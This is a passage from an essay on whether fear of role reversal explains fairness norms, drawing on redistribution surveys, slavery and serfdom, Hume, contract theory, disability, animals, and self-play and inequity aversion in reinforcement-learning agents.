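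General warnings about AI may have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a co-author, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed, which Menon and Zhang see as a challenge to the idea that a more immediate threat builds support for safety nets. Perhaps people can still assume that AI will take somebody else's job unless they see a figure for their own occupation. People may also find the threat easier to believe now than in early 2024.

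Even workers who feel threatened may want something other than redistribution. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, and this group supported redistribution most strongly. The others cared more about purpose, company or status. When workers expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, pessimism about politics and belief that the system is "rigged" increased more steeply among this second group than among those motivated by pay.

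Cash benefits can't fully insure people against losing a job they value for these other reasons. A fifth of workers in the survey would refuse to leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Jacobs suggests this may help explain why earlier automation increased support for right-wing populist parties, many of which oppose larger welfare payments. The survey shows only correlations, but it gives a reason to doubt that fear of losing one's position always increases support for redistribution.

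Evidence from earlier automation may also be a poor guide to AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* suggests, from evidence in Western Europe, that people expect AI to have different winners and losers from technologies that mainly replaced workers. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution* (2026), a trial under way in Japan, tests more directly whether beliefs about AI's effect on jobs change support for redistribution. It is due to finish in March 2027.

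### When uncertainty helps the weak

In the example with incomes of 9, 36 and 64, nobody is uncertain, and the middle earner opposes lasting redistribution because he knows he will rise. Uncertainty increases support for redistribution, because anyone who dislikes risk would give up some income to avoid it. A self-interested person should therefore support complete sharing if he would give up more income to avoid risk than he expects to earn above the average.

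In the three-income model, the middle earner expects an income about $3,750 above the average. If his satisfaction rises with the square root of his income, he would give up about $5,370 to avoid the risk. That is more than the $3,750 he would lose by sharing, so he supports it. He would oppose sharing if he had better odds of rising, had less to lose by falling or cared less about risk.

Hope of rising is a much weaker reason to oppose an income floor than to oppose complete sharing. If a tax on the highest earners raises the lowest income in the model from $16,000 to $20,000, each high earner pays about $5,870. The middle earner loses about $310 on average, because he might become a high earner. He still supports the floor if his risk aversion is above about 0.12, but he supports complete sharing only if it is above 0.35. A floor was also the most common choice in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's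 experiments.

High earners in this model can fall only one step at a time, so none of them could need the floor in the next period, and they have no selfish reason to pay for one that covers only that period. Over two periods, they have a 23% chance of ending up at the bottom, which gives them some reason to want a floor that lasts. If they could never fall to the bottom, they would have no selfish reason to want even a permanent floor, however uncertain everyone else's future was.

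## How elites with secure hereditary status treated those below them

A high earner today might want an income floor because they could lose their position. For much of history, birth protected elites from that risk. A Russian nobleman could lose his money, but bad luck would not make him a serf. He had secure status, meaning a superior position that he and his heirs did not expect to lose.

### Two explanations of why nobles lacked pity

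The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues in *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, that people pity only the misfortunes they believe they could suffer themselves. He says kings have no pity for their subjects because they never expect to be ordinary men, and nobles look down on the common people because no nobleman will ever be one of them. He thinks the Turks are kinder than western Europeans because under their arbitrary government anyone may lose his rank and wealth overnight. He therefore wants a tutor to make his pupil feel that within a year he might be rowing an Algerian galley under the lash.

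In Rousseau's version of the argument, the pupil doesn't have to calculate what he will get back, because fear of falling makes him pity people who have already fallen. But Rousseau supports his claim that the Turks are gentle only with the tone of eastern romances. The claim is also weakened by his use of the galleys of Algiers to frighten the boy, since Algiers belonged to the Ottoman Empire.

The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, attributes the same coldness to how little the ranks resembled one another. He argues that people feel for those whose feelings they can imagine, and that where ranks are fixed, each rank lives so differently that its members scarcely believe the others belong to the same human race. His example is a letter that the aristocrat Madame de Sévigné wrote to her daughter in 1675, after a tax revolt in Brittany. She reports that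 the authorities in Rennes had expelled the residents of a whole street and forbidden anyone to shelter them, on pain of death. Old men, children and women who had just given birth were wandering about in tears. A fiddler who had helped start the riot had died on the wheel, and his body had been quartered and displayed at the corners of the town. She then mentions a friend's visit to her woods in enchanting weather. In a later letter she jokes that only one man a week is now broken on the wheel and that a hanging seems quite refreshing.

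Tocqueville insists that Madame de Sévigné was not cruel. He writes that she loved her children and treated her own servants kindly, but had no clear idea of what suffering was like for anyone who was not "a person of quality".

Tocqueville's remarks on England suggest that fear of losing rank may not make nobles kinder, though it should if Rousseau is right. Where birth alone decides rank, Tocqueville writes, a man "does not fear to sink" and can talk freely to people of other ranks. Once money also counts, the privileged constantly fear losing their place. The English responded by avoiding strangers, and even small favours, in case these led to an unsuitable acquaintance. Tocqueville describes manners rather than charity, so this doesn't refute Rousseau, but it shows that people who fear falling can guard their own position instead of improving the one they might fall into.

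### Slavery in the West Indies

White colonists in the eighteenth-century West Indies had no prospect of becoming slaves, because slavery passed from mother to child. The historian Elsa Goveia's *The West Indian Slave Laws of the Eighteenth Century* compares the laws of the Spanish, French and British colonies. All three gave slaves some protection on paper, and the laws that slave owners had not written themselves gave the most.

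The Spanish colonies inherited a thirteenth-century code, the *Siete Partidas*, which called slavery contrary to natural reason and forbade masters to starve their slaves or to kill or wound them without a judge's order. Courts had instructions to hear slaves who claimed to be free. Slaves could also buy their freedom in instalments, a custom that later became law. In Spanish Louisiana, according to 64 Parishes, an owner had to name a fair market price if a slave asked for one, and wealthy planters complained that such laws were too lenient. By one estimate, Cuba had 30,847 free people of colour and 44,333 slaves in 1774.

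France issued its slave code, the Code Noir, in 1685. According to the National Park Service's *Transcription of "The Code Noir" (The Black Code)*, it required masters to feed and care for slaves too old or sick to work, banned them from torturing or mutilating slaves, and ordered officials to prosecute masters who killed one. It forbade selling a husband, wife and young children separately if they had the same master. It also prescribed death for a slave who struck his master in the face, and the loss of both ears for one who ran away for a month.

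In the British islands, assemblies of slave owners made the laws. A seventeenth-century Barbados act fined a master £15 if his slave died under punishment and nobody proved malice. St Vincent prohibited mutilation, but the same law fined anyone £10 for removing an iron collar from a slave without the owner's consent.

Even the better laws depended on officials who were reluctant to use them. The French crown's attorney was supposed to be the slaves' guardian, but he prosecuted them far more often than he defended them. In 1771 the crown told its officials to reprove abusive masters in secret, so that slaves would go on believing a master could do no wrong. In 1788 a coffee planter named Le Jeune was accused of killing four slaves and severely burning two more under torture. The judges dismissed the case because they were afraid of local opinion. A year later Spain issued a new protective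 code, but resistance from planters, above all in Cuba, forced the government to withdraw most of it by 1791.

The kings who issued these codes were no more likely to become slaves than the planters were, so fear of reversal can't explain why they offered more protection. Their motives included religious conformity and public order. Goveia cites the historian Lucien Peytraud's view that Colbert, the minister mainly responsible for the Code Noir, wanted to protect slaves for commercial reasons. A king also gave up much less than a planter did by limiting planters' power. As the French colonies came to depend more on slavery, the crown became less concerned for the slaves.

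### Serfdom in Russia

Russian serfs had more in common with their masters, since nearly all of them shared a nationality, a language and a religion. The New York Review of Books' *The Lash and the Knout* (1987), a review of Peter Kolchin's book *Unfree Labor*, sets out how he compares them with slaves in the American South:

| | Russian serfs | Slaves in the American South |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | about half | about a third |
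| Share whose owner held more than 200 people | 80.8% | 2.4% |
| Owners with more than 1,000 people | 3,358 | 1 |
| Owner's usual residence | away from the estate | on the plantation |
| Marriage | legally valid | no legal standing |

Serfs had some protections that slaves lacked. They supported themselves from their own allotments of land, and their village communes had broad authority over local affairs. The Church sanctified their marriages, and imperial decrees forbade owners to sell family members separately, though owners often did so anyway. Much of the enforcement came from custom, because serfs lived in their own country under traditions older than their bondage.

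Serfs were, however, materially worse off than Southern slaves. Their death rate was more than a third higher, partly because of a harsher climate and poorer soil. Few nobles felt any duty to look after them. Nicholas Turgenev, a relative of the novelist, remarked that in Russia "noblesse n'oblige pas" (nobility brings no obligations). Shared origins didn't create much fellow feeling either. Some nobles claimed that their own bones were white and those of peasants black. Even if Tocqueville is right that people sympathise with those who resemble them, an elite can persuade itself that its compatriots are fundamentally different.

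Kolchin thinks Southern planters took more interest in their slaves partly because they lived among them. Imports of slaves had also ended and prices had risen, so a planter lost more when a slave died. Abolitionists were attacking slavery, so planters wanted to show that their slaves lived well. These motives could all affect a planter who was certain he would never be a slave.

### Feudal lords and caste

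Tocqueville's feudal lord was secure in his rank but still accepted obligations to his serfs. He believed that he and they had different natures, yet honour required him to defend the people on his land, even at the risk of his life. In return, they devoted themselves to his service. Tocqueville stresses that these duties came from a particular social bond and extended only to a lord's own people, which fits Madame de Sévigné's kindness to her servants and indifference to the people of Rennes. The lord did not need to imagine becoming a serf to accept these duties, because he already depended on his serfs' loyalty.

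Caste in South Asia is one of the unequal conventions that Hwang and colleagues want to explain. Custom entitled many service families to a share of the harvest from the landowners they worked for, but the landowners often had the most power to decide whether to honour that right. Belief in rebirth did give upper-caste Hindus one reason to think about reversal. The *Chandogya Upanishad*, an ancient scripture, teaches that people who behave well will return in one of the higher castes, while those who behave badly may return as a dog, a pig or an outcaste.

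The belief that conduct affects rebirth appears to give even the most secure Brahmin a chance of reversal and a personal reason to behave well. But in traditional Hindu law, good conduct included keeping the rules of one's own caste, so a Brahmin who refused to eat with an outcaste could believe he was lowering his own risk of a bad rebirth. The same doctrine allowed him to think that the outcaste deserved his position. Legal equality came much later and from the state, when India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the constitution's drafting committee, came from an untouchable caste.

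### What these comparisons can establish

The French historian Marc Bloch thought the main purpose of comparing societies was to observe their differences. Planters, Russian nobles and feudal lords all had almost no chance of joining the people below them, but they treated those people differently. Something other than the chance of role reversal must explain the differences. The comparison supports this conclusion fairly well, because the conclusion doesn't depend on the societies being alike in other respects.

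Historical evidence can't establish how much kinder these elites would have been if their positions had been insecure, because there is no matching group of insecure elites to compare them with. Even ranking the treatment that people received is difficult. Kolchin found, for example, that slaves were punished more often than serfs but less severely. Laws are a poor measure too, since a ban on mutilating slaves may have been passed because masters were humane or because they were mutilating slaves.

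### When masters could become slaves

The ancient Mediterranean comes closer to the missing comparison, because war or piracy could turn a free person into a slave. In *On Master and Slave*, the 47th of his letters to his friend Lucilius, Seneca uses this danger to argue for kindness to slaves, advising, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He mentions high-born Romans who became shepherds or caretakers of cottages. When an imagined reader protests that he has no master, Seneca answers that the reader is still young, and asks how old Hecuba, Croesus and Plato were when they entered captivity.

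Seneca wanted masters to talk to their slaves, invite some of them to dinner and stop whipping them. He did not ask anyone to free them, and he denied that he was offering slaves in general the cap that symbolised freedom. Slavery lasted for centuries after he wrote. He also does not suggest that the danger of being enslaved themselves had made most masters gentler, since he calls the Romans "excessively haughty, cruel, and insulting" to their slaves.

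The three conditions for the role-reversal argument help explain why. Suppose a landowner thought he had a 1% chance of becoming a slave. A general ban on slavery would be worth it to him only if it gave a slave more than 99 times what it took from a master. Freedom might be worth more than 99 times the labour of one slave, but a rich Roman could own hundreds of slaves and would lose the labour of all of them.

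The link between how a Roman treated his slaves and how he would be treated if enslaved was also weak. A pirate who captured him neither knew nor cared how he had treated them. Seneca's best example is Callistus, a former slave who did remember how his master had treated him. The master had put him up for sale with the worthless slaves, but Callistus later became so powerful that people queued at his door. Seneca saw the former master in the line and watched Callistus turn him away. A master had good reason to be decent to a slave who might become this powerful, but most slaves never did.

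Free people could also protect themselves without protecting everyone. In the early sixth century BC, the Athenian lawmaker Solon banned the enslavement of Athenians for debt. The reform helped poor citizens, who had a real chance of being enslaved this way, but Athens went on buying foreigners as slaves. Europeans did much the same in Rousseau's day, when North African corsairs could still enslave them. European states and churches ransomed these captives while European ships carried enslaved Africans to the plantations.

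### Abolition without fear of enslavement

Many people who opposed slavery had no reason to fear it for themselves. When James Somersett refused to go on serving his master in England, Lord Mansfield freed him in 1772 because no English law allowed his master to hold him by force. Organised agitation against West Indian slavery began in Britain in the 1780s, and Goveia attributes much of the later improvement in the British islands' slave laws to pressure from these humanitarian critics. In Russia, the intelligentsia, many officials and even some serf owners turned against serfdom.

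Rousseau's maxim can't explain any of this, unless people can fear something that won't happen to them. Tocqueville offers a better explanation. He thinks that as people become more equal, they find it easier to imagine the suffering of strangers and even of enemies, and that they will relieve it "when they can do so without much hurting themselves". This fits the British campaigners who owned no slaves, though abolition did cost the public money, as Parliament set aside £20 million in 1833 to compensate the owners. But it doesn't explain why some serf owners turned against serfdom when it was their own source of income.

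Tocqueville thought that people sympathised only with their equals. White Americans were unusually mild towards one another but had little compassion for their slaves. He could think of no country other than the United States that had gone fifty years without executing anyone for a political offence. Rousseau could have explained the pattern equally well, because white Americans could rise and fall only among themselves.

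A defender of the role-reversal account could reply that people first learned to value fairness among equals, where it benefited them, and that abolitionists later applied it to slaves. That is plausible, but role reversal would then explain only where the value came from, not why some people extended it to slaves while others with the same upbringing did not.

### Revolt, labour and religion

A master who would never be a slave might still fear a revolt. Unlike illness or shipwreck, a revolt is a danger he can reduce by force. Suppose a planter faces a 5% chance of a revolt that would cost him 1,000. He would pay up to 50 to prevent it. If decent treatment would prevent it for 40 and armed patrols would prevent it for 10, he will choose the patrols. A higher chance of revolt would make him willing to spend more on prevention, but patrols would still be cheaper than decent treatment.

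West Indian governments usually chose force. In the Danish islands, slave laws became harsher as slaves increasingly outnumbered whites. An ordinance of 1733 threatened slaves with branding, dismemberment and hanging, and the historian Waldemar Westergaard thought it provoked that year's rebellion on St John. In Dutch Guiana, settlers who feared the communities of escaped slaves in the interior treated the slaves on their own estates more brutally.

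The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that fear of revolt had a different result in nineteenth-century Europe, where elites extended the vote mainly to avoid revolution. Elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but the poor would have expected them to break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor some power to enforce the bargain. The two cases are compatible if it was easier to repress slaves on a small island than workers in a large industrial city.

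Scarcity of labour can also either strengthen or weaken workers' position. Workers who are hard to replace can demand better terms if they are free to leave. Kolchin traces both serfdom and American slavery to a shortage of labour that landowners solved by taking away this freedom. By the early seventeenth century, Russian peasants had lost the right to move. In the Caribbean, some slaves regained a way to leave by escaping to Puerto Rico, which gave asylum to fugitives from non-Spanish islands if they became Catholics. The nearby Danish islands responded with harsh laws against runaways.

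An owner's interest in keeping his slaves alive depended on the price of replacing them. Treatment of slaves improved in the American South after imports ended, and became somewhat more humane in the Dutch colonies after the abolition of the slave trade. But this interest ended when a slave could no longer work. Several colonies had to forbid masters to abandon old and disabled slaves, and in the British islands the aim was largely to keep these slaves from becoming a burden on the public.

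Religion gave slaves claims that didn't depend on their market value. The Code Noir required masters to have slaves baptised and let them rest on Sundays, and forbade forcing them to marry. These rules lost support when they seemed to threaten control over slaves. Colonists neglected or obstructed religious instruction, and Fénelon, a French official in the islands, came to believe that the safety of the whites required keeping slaves in "the most profound ignorance".

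## Those whose position no decision-maker could ever occupy

A person who keeps a norm only because he may one day need it has no reason to extend it to beings whose place he can never take. Pirates could capture a Roman master and sell him into slavery, but no misfortune can turn a farmer into a hen, make a hearing adult deaf from birth, or move someone alive today to the year 2300.

A decision-maker may still have an excellent reason to protect other weak parties. Whether the norm also protects beings whose position he could never occupy then depends on how easily he can leave them out.

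### Hume's weaker creatures

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gives the best-known example in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason, but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them suffer for provoking it. He thinks the laws of humanity would bind people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever humans wanted. He reasons that rules of justice exist only because they are useful, and people who can take what they like without inconvenience have no use for them.

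Hume's test is whether the weak can retaliate, which is different from whether the strong might become weak. A patient in a coma can't retaliate, but anyone might be in a coma next year, so people have a selfish reason to want good care for coma patients. Slaves in the West Indies could revolt, but no planter would ever become a slave. Hume's imagined creatures can't retaliate, and no human could become one of them. Humans might be in the same position if they lived alongside far superior AI.

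Hume says this is plainly the situation of animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the American Indians, and that this "made us throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The example is awkward for him, because gentle treatment was supposed to survive where justice did not. In many nations, he writes, men also reduced women to something like slavery. Men were strong enough to keep women there as long as they stayed united, but women could usually charm some men into breaking the alliance. If he is right, women gained their share of rights because men were divided, not because men feared becoming women.

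### Who counts as a contributor

The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on mutual benefit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Le Pargneux explains, Gauthier argues that self-interested people do better over time if they accept moral constraints, because others will exclude anyone who doesn't. But they would agree only to constraints that benefit everyone who takes part. They know who they are when they bargain, unlike Rawls's choosers.

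Gauthier accepts that people who need more than they can produce are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory" (quoted in Nussbaum, 2003, *Beyond the Social Contract*). He makes an exception for the old, who earned their care by working earlier in life. Workers would also have reason to insure care for the old, since most expect to become old themselves. Neither reason covers a child born with a severe disability, who has not worked and whose position no working adult will ever occupy.

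Gauthier's agreement leaves such people out because the other parties would gain nothing by including them. Eggers argues in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that their inability to agree to anything is not the obstacle, since the agreement is hypothetical and nobody actually has to consent.

The political theorist Brian Barry called such theories "justice as mutual advantage". He objected that they leave the powerless without protection, although most people think justice matters most when power is very unequal. This objection is serious for Gauthier's theory as an account of what people owe one another, but less damaging to the role-reversal account, which is meant to explain how fairness norms arose and need not justify the result. A real mechanism may have left some people out, so the explanation is in doubt only if people often do protect those it leaves out.

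The philosopher Allen Buchanan raised a different problem for what he called "justice as reciprocity", the view that people have claims of justice only if they contribute. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes his complaint that such a theory may leave no way to ask whether a society's basic framework for cooperation is just, although the framework determines who can contribute. For example, someone who can't learn to read may be a good herder but unable to find work in a city full of offices. Nussbaum makes a similar point about wheelchair users, who can do many jobs if buildings have ramps. People without disabilities have physical limits too, but buildings already accommodate those limits, for example by having steps low enough for them to climb.

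Buchanan's complaint also applies to role reversal, because the strong have some control over which positions are weak. A literate elite that makes every good job depend on written examinations lowers its own risk of falling, so it has less reason to want a norm that protects people at the bottom. Schmidtz still places reciprocity at the core of a just society, but he thinks any single principle is only one element of justice.

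### People with disabilities from birth

Insurance does give people a reason to support those who become disabled. According to Nussbaum, even the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who opposes laws protecting the rights of disabled people, grants that anyone might have a disabling accident and would want protection from the worst consequences.

This reason need not extend to people who have been disabled all their lives. Suppose that ten people in a community of 1,000 have had a severe disability since birth, and another 20 will acquire a similar one. Supporting one disabled person costs 99 units, which the 990 people without a disability from birth share equally. The support is worth 297 units to the person who gets it. Each of the 990 can then expect the following:

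| Who gets support | Cost | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only people who become disabled later | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone with a severe disability | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Supporting everyone is better for the 990 than supporting nobody, so they might well describe it as insurance. But they do better still by leaving out the ten people whose position they could never be in.

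Nussbaum thinks it is arbitrary to separate the two groups. Someone who becomes paralysed at twenty and stays paralysed has more in common with a person disabled from birth than with someone who is ill for a week. This is a good moral argument, but a purely self-interested adult would still have a reason to draw the line at birth, because he could still become ill or disabled but knows he was not born disabled.

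Adults do run the related risk of having a disabled child. Nussbaum describes the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and she will always need others to wash, dress and feed her. Any couple planning a family has a reason to want good public support for people like Sesha, because they don't know whether their own child will need it.

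The role-reversal argument still partly applies, because the couple really are uncertain whether they will have a disabled child. But the child would occupy the weaker position, so the argument works only if the parents already care what happens to their child. It gives no reason to people who expect no more children or grandchildren. The argument is weaker still in its genetic version, which measures success by offspring. If a disabled child will never have children, supporting the child increases genetic success only if it helps the parents or other relatives raise more children.

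### Animals

Animals lack even this indirect protection, because humans cannot have a calf or a hen as a child. Only someone who believes in rebirth as an animal could think he risked becoming one.

In *Beyond "Compassion and Humanity"*, Nussbaum quotes Rawls's view that cruelty to animals is wrong and that their capacity for pleasure and pain imposes duties of compassion. But Rawls places these duties outside his theory of justice, which leaves animals in much the same position as Hume's creatures. In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum (2006) treats disability, nationality and species membership as problems that social contract theories have neglected.

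Some severely disabled people have no greater mental abilities than some animals. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that social contract theory cannot justify giving these people's interests more weight than those of animals with equal or greater abilities. Role reversal can explain some of the difference in treatment. A brain injury might leave any adult with the mental abilities of a dog, so adults have a selfish reason to want good care for people with brain injuries, but not for dogs. However, this reason depends on how a person lost their mental abilities, not on what the person or the dog can feel, and it does not extend to people who never had those abilities.

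### People not yet born

Future people are a less straightforward case, because each generation comes after one and before another, and so in a sense occupies both positions. But whether a generation is protected by a norm does not depend on whether it keeps that norm itself. People who lived in 1800 have already left us whatever they were going to leave, and nothing we do for the people of 2200 can change it. A self-interested generation would therefore take what it inherited and pass on as little as it liked.

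Fairness norms can work better between neighbouring generations because their lives overlap. A farmer who ruins his soil may find in old age that his children are unable or unwilling to feed him. But if he buries poison that will leak in 300 years, the people it harms can't make him regret it. Barry argued in 1978 that Hume's conditions for justice cannot hold between people who never live at the same time.

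Selection could in principle favour a habit of conserving resources for distant descendants, but a forest spared by one family benefits everyone's great-grandchildren, including those of families that cut down as many trees as they could.

### Who may stand behind the veil

A philosopher can avoid all these limits by deciding what the choosers don't know. Suppose a chooser is equally likely to be a farmer or each of three hens, and a ban on cages would lower the farmer's welfare by 2 and raise each hen's by 1. The ban's average benefit is (3/4 × 1) − (1/4 × 2) = 0.25, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept it. A real farmer can't turn out to be a hen, so he would still lose 2 however often he imagined being one. Natural selection likewise responds only to real uncertainty, such as a mongoose mother's uncertainty about which pup is hers.

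Rawls included far fewer beings than his method allows. His choosers know that their strength and intelligence lie within "the normal range". He leaves care for disabled people to later legislation, and excludes animals because they can't reciprocate. Nussbaum thinks these exclusions follow from Rawls's starting point. He accepts Hume's view that justice arises among people of roughly equal power, and he treats cooperation as a bargain from which all expect to gain. Including people who may cost more than they contribute would defeat the purpose of such a bargain. Rawls acknowledged that his theory might fail for animals and disabled people.

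Other philosophers have tried to extend the veil. Mark Rowlands, for example, argues that it should also hide the choosers' species. In his chapter *Contractualism and Animals*, Peter Carruthers considers what follows if no animal is a rational agent in the relevant sense. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals (1)*, he argues that people would not agree to basic rights for animals unless they already had moral beliefs about them. Norcross makes the opposite complaint, that the well-known versions of contract theory assume from the start that animals lack basic moral standing.

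Both complaints have some force. Someone has to decide who might be behind the veil before anyone can choose from behind it. Reasoning from behind the veil can show what impartiality among a given set of beings would require, but it can't explain why anyone cares about those beings.

### When broad norms are cheaper

When excluding people costs more than helping them, the strong may protect even those whose position they could never occupy. In the disability example, the narrower norm requires someone to check when each disability began. If checking costs more than 33 units for each of the 30 disabled people, a third of the cost of supporting one of them, the other 990 are better off helping everyone. Mistakes add to the cost, because a strict test might wrongly turn away someone who had paid for protection.

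Hume gives an example of a broad rule from the sexual morality of his time. He thought societies demanded fidelity from wives because children need the care of both parents for so long. Yet people held women past childbearing to the same rule. One of his explanations is that exempting older women would set a bad example to younger ones, who would look forward to the same freedom and begin to take the rule less seriously while they could still have children.

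Carruthers argues similarly for giving rights to all humans. There is no sharp boundary between an adult who is slow to learn and one with a severe intellectual disability, so a rule that tied rights to intelligence would be dangerous and would give anyone near the boundary reason to worry.

This reply rescues the role-reversal mechanism by extending its protection to those whose position no decision-maker could occupy. But the protection weakens as it becomes easier to tell them apart from everyone else. A medical record may be enough to show that a disability dates from birth, and animals can be distinguished from humans on sight.

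### Sympathy and habit

Hume's other explanation is psychological. He writes that "general rules are often extended beyond the principle whence they first arise", because the imagination doesn't adjust to every exception. People who have learned to condemn infidelity go on condemning it when the original reason no longer applies. Binmore similarly suggests that people first treated strangers fairly because they mistook them for family.

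Sympathy could spread in the same way. A man who learns to pity injured neighbours, partly because he may be injured himself, might also pity an injured dog. As with the abolitionists, a mechanism other than role reversal has to extend the concern. Selection would tend to remove pity for dogs if helping them left people much worse off, unless pity for dogs and pity for neighbours were hard to separate.

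Kant denied that people owe anything to animals directly, but he thought that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too. If so, a community has a selfish reason to discourage cruelty to animals, which gives them a little more protection.

Protection that depends on spillover will probably favour animals that remind people of themselves, so a dog that whimpers will get more of it than a fish, regardless of what the fish feels. Hume's remarks about the American Indians show that the strong may not extend sympathy even to other humans if they think themselves superior enough.

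### Trustees

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that the parties to a moral contract could act as trustees for those who can't take part, and Rawls's choosers already do this for future generations. Nussbaum objects to using trustees in Rawls's theory for people with disabilities, because these people would then count only because some other party cared about them, and people bargaining for their own advantage have no obvious reason to care. She prefers Scanlon's alternative, which is to accept that a contract explains only part of morality.

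Her objection is about dignity, and trustees can still be effective. Other voters may never need anything from a disabled child, but they have to deal with the child's parents. In Pennsylvania, an association founded by parents sued the state and won free public schooling for children with intellectual disabilities in 1972. Congress gave disabled children throughout the United States a similar right in 1975.

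These children benefited from their parents' power, which is a different mechanism from role reversal. It works only if the trustees already care about the children and other people need the trustees' votes or fear their lawsuits. Hens and people not yet born can have trustees only if someone volunteers.

### Why people protect animals anyway

People do voluntarily protect animals, whose position they could never occupy. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned conventional battery cages for hens from 2012. Nussbaum begins her essay on animals with a finding by the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala that circus animals lived in cramped cages and suffered fear. In that case, the court upheld a ban on exhibiting several species in a ruling from 2000.

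Some of this may be self-interest, since cattle are valuable property and crowded hens can spread disease. But it is hard to see what a judge gains when a circus loses its tigers. Nussbaum explains concern about vulnerable people by saying that most of us count other people's good as part of our own. This motive, which is different from insuring ourselves against future misfortune, could also extend to animals.

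Hume expected justice to spread from families to whole societies, and then between societies, as people discovered that dealing fairly with one another was useful. Animal protection has gone further than he predicted, and usefulness doesn't explain why, since hens were already useful to people who kept them in small cages. Hens still depend on what Hume called "our permission", because a legislature that gave them more space could take it away and they could do nothing about it.

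## Self-play and inequity aversion in artificial learning agents

Programmers can make an artificial agent take turns in the stronger and weaker positions. They often do so in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to take better-rewarded actions more often. When several agents learn together, each has to adapt to others that are also changing.

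Many such agents learn through self-play, in which a system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. A program that learns Go this way plays both Black and White. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mention in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that programmers can show it the board from the perspective of the player about to move, so that anything it learns with one colour also applies to the other. They add that game theorists have linked fairness to the idea that any participant might end up in any player's place, much as in Rawls's veil of ignorance.

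Self-play gives a policy a 50% chance of reversal. Whether this makes the policy fair depends on how the programmers assign rewards.

### One policy in both seats

Suppose two copies of a policy play an ultimatum game over 10 units. The proposer can offer only 5 or 1, and the responder always accepts 5.

| Outcome | Proposer's reward | Responder's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
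| Offer of 1, accepted | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Offer of 1, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the programmers train both copies on the sum of the two rewards, the policy learns to accept every offer, because a refusal loses all 10 units. Compared with an even split, a stingy offer gives the proposer 4 more units and the responder 4 fewer, so the sum stays the same if the offer is accepted. Offers of 5 earn more on average while the policy still refuses some low offers, but once it accepts them all, the sum is always 10. Training then no longer affects offers, which may end up fair or stingy.

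The sum of the two agents' rewards is twice what someone with an even chance of being in either position would get on average, so a policy trained on it behaves like Harsanyi's chooser. It will share food with a hungrier partner, because the partner gains more than the sharer loses, but it has no preference between ways of dividing a fixed total reward. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that a shared reward also removes the conflict of interest that makes cooperation difficult.

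The programmers could instead train each copy on the reward for its own seat. A responder offered 1 gets 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing, so it learns to accept. Once it refuses fewer than four ninths of low offers, the proposer earns more by offering 1 than by offering 5, and the policy moves towards a split of 9 and 1. The policy receives the 1 as often as the 9, but training never counts the responder's loss against the proposer's move. Fair offers may survive if the proposer stops making low offers before the responder has learned to accept them. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a self-play system that could offer 50% or 10% began with low offers and shifted towards fair ones, which were more likely to succeed.

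Using a separate network for each seat doesn't change these incentives. It only ensures that training in one seat can't accidentally alter behaviour in the other. Fairness depends on whether the two seats share a reward, and in self-play they often don't. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains language models on competitive games, compares several methods that train one model for both roles but calculate the learning signal separately for each. This teaches the model to play both roles well, but not necessarily fairly.

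### Adding inequity aversion to the reward

Programmers can also build a preference for equality into the reward itself. They usually take the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent's reward is

own payoff − *α* × (how far others are ahead) − *β* × (how far others are behind),

with each difference averaged over all the other agents. The number *α* measures aversion to having less, and *β* measures aversion to having more.

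In the ultimatum example, a proposer who gets 9 while the responder gets 1 has a reward of 9 − 8*β*, so it does better by offering half only if *β* is above 1/2. A responder who accepts the 1 has a reward of 1 − 8*α*, so it refuses if *α* is above 1/8. A mild aversion in the responder can therefore prevent this split as well as a strong one in the proposer can, but only if the responder can refuse.

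Torsell used simulations to test whether such a preference would spread by itself. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built it into their agents. Groups of five agents moved around a simple video-game world collecting apples, and each could see how much reward the others had recently received.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and every agent would rather let the others do it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games an agent can fine another, which takes 50 units from the target and costs the agent 1. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both. Inequity aversion had these effects:

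| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to having more | large improvement, but most of the group had to have it | small improvement when all five had it |
| Aversion to having less | no improvement | large improvement, even when only one of the five had it |

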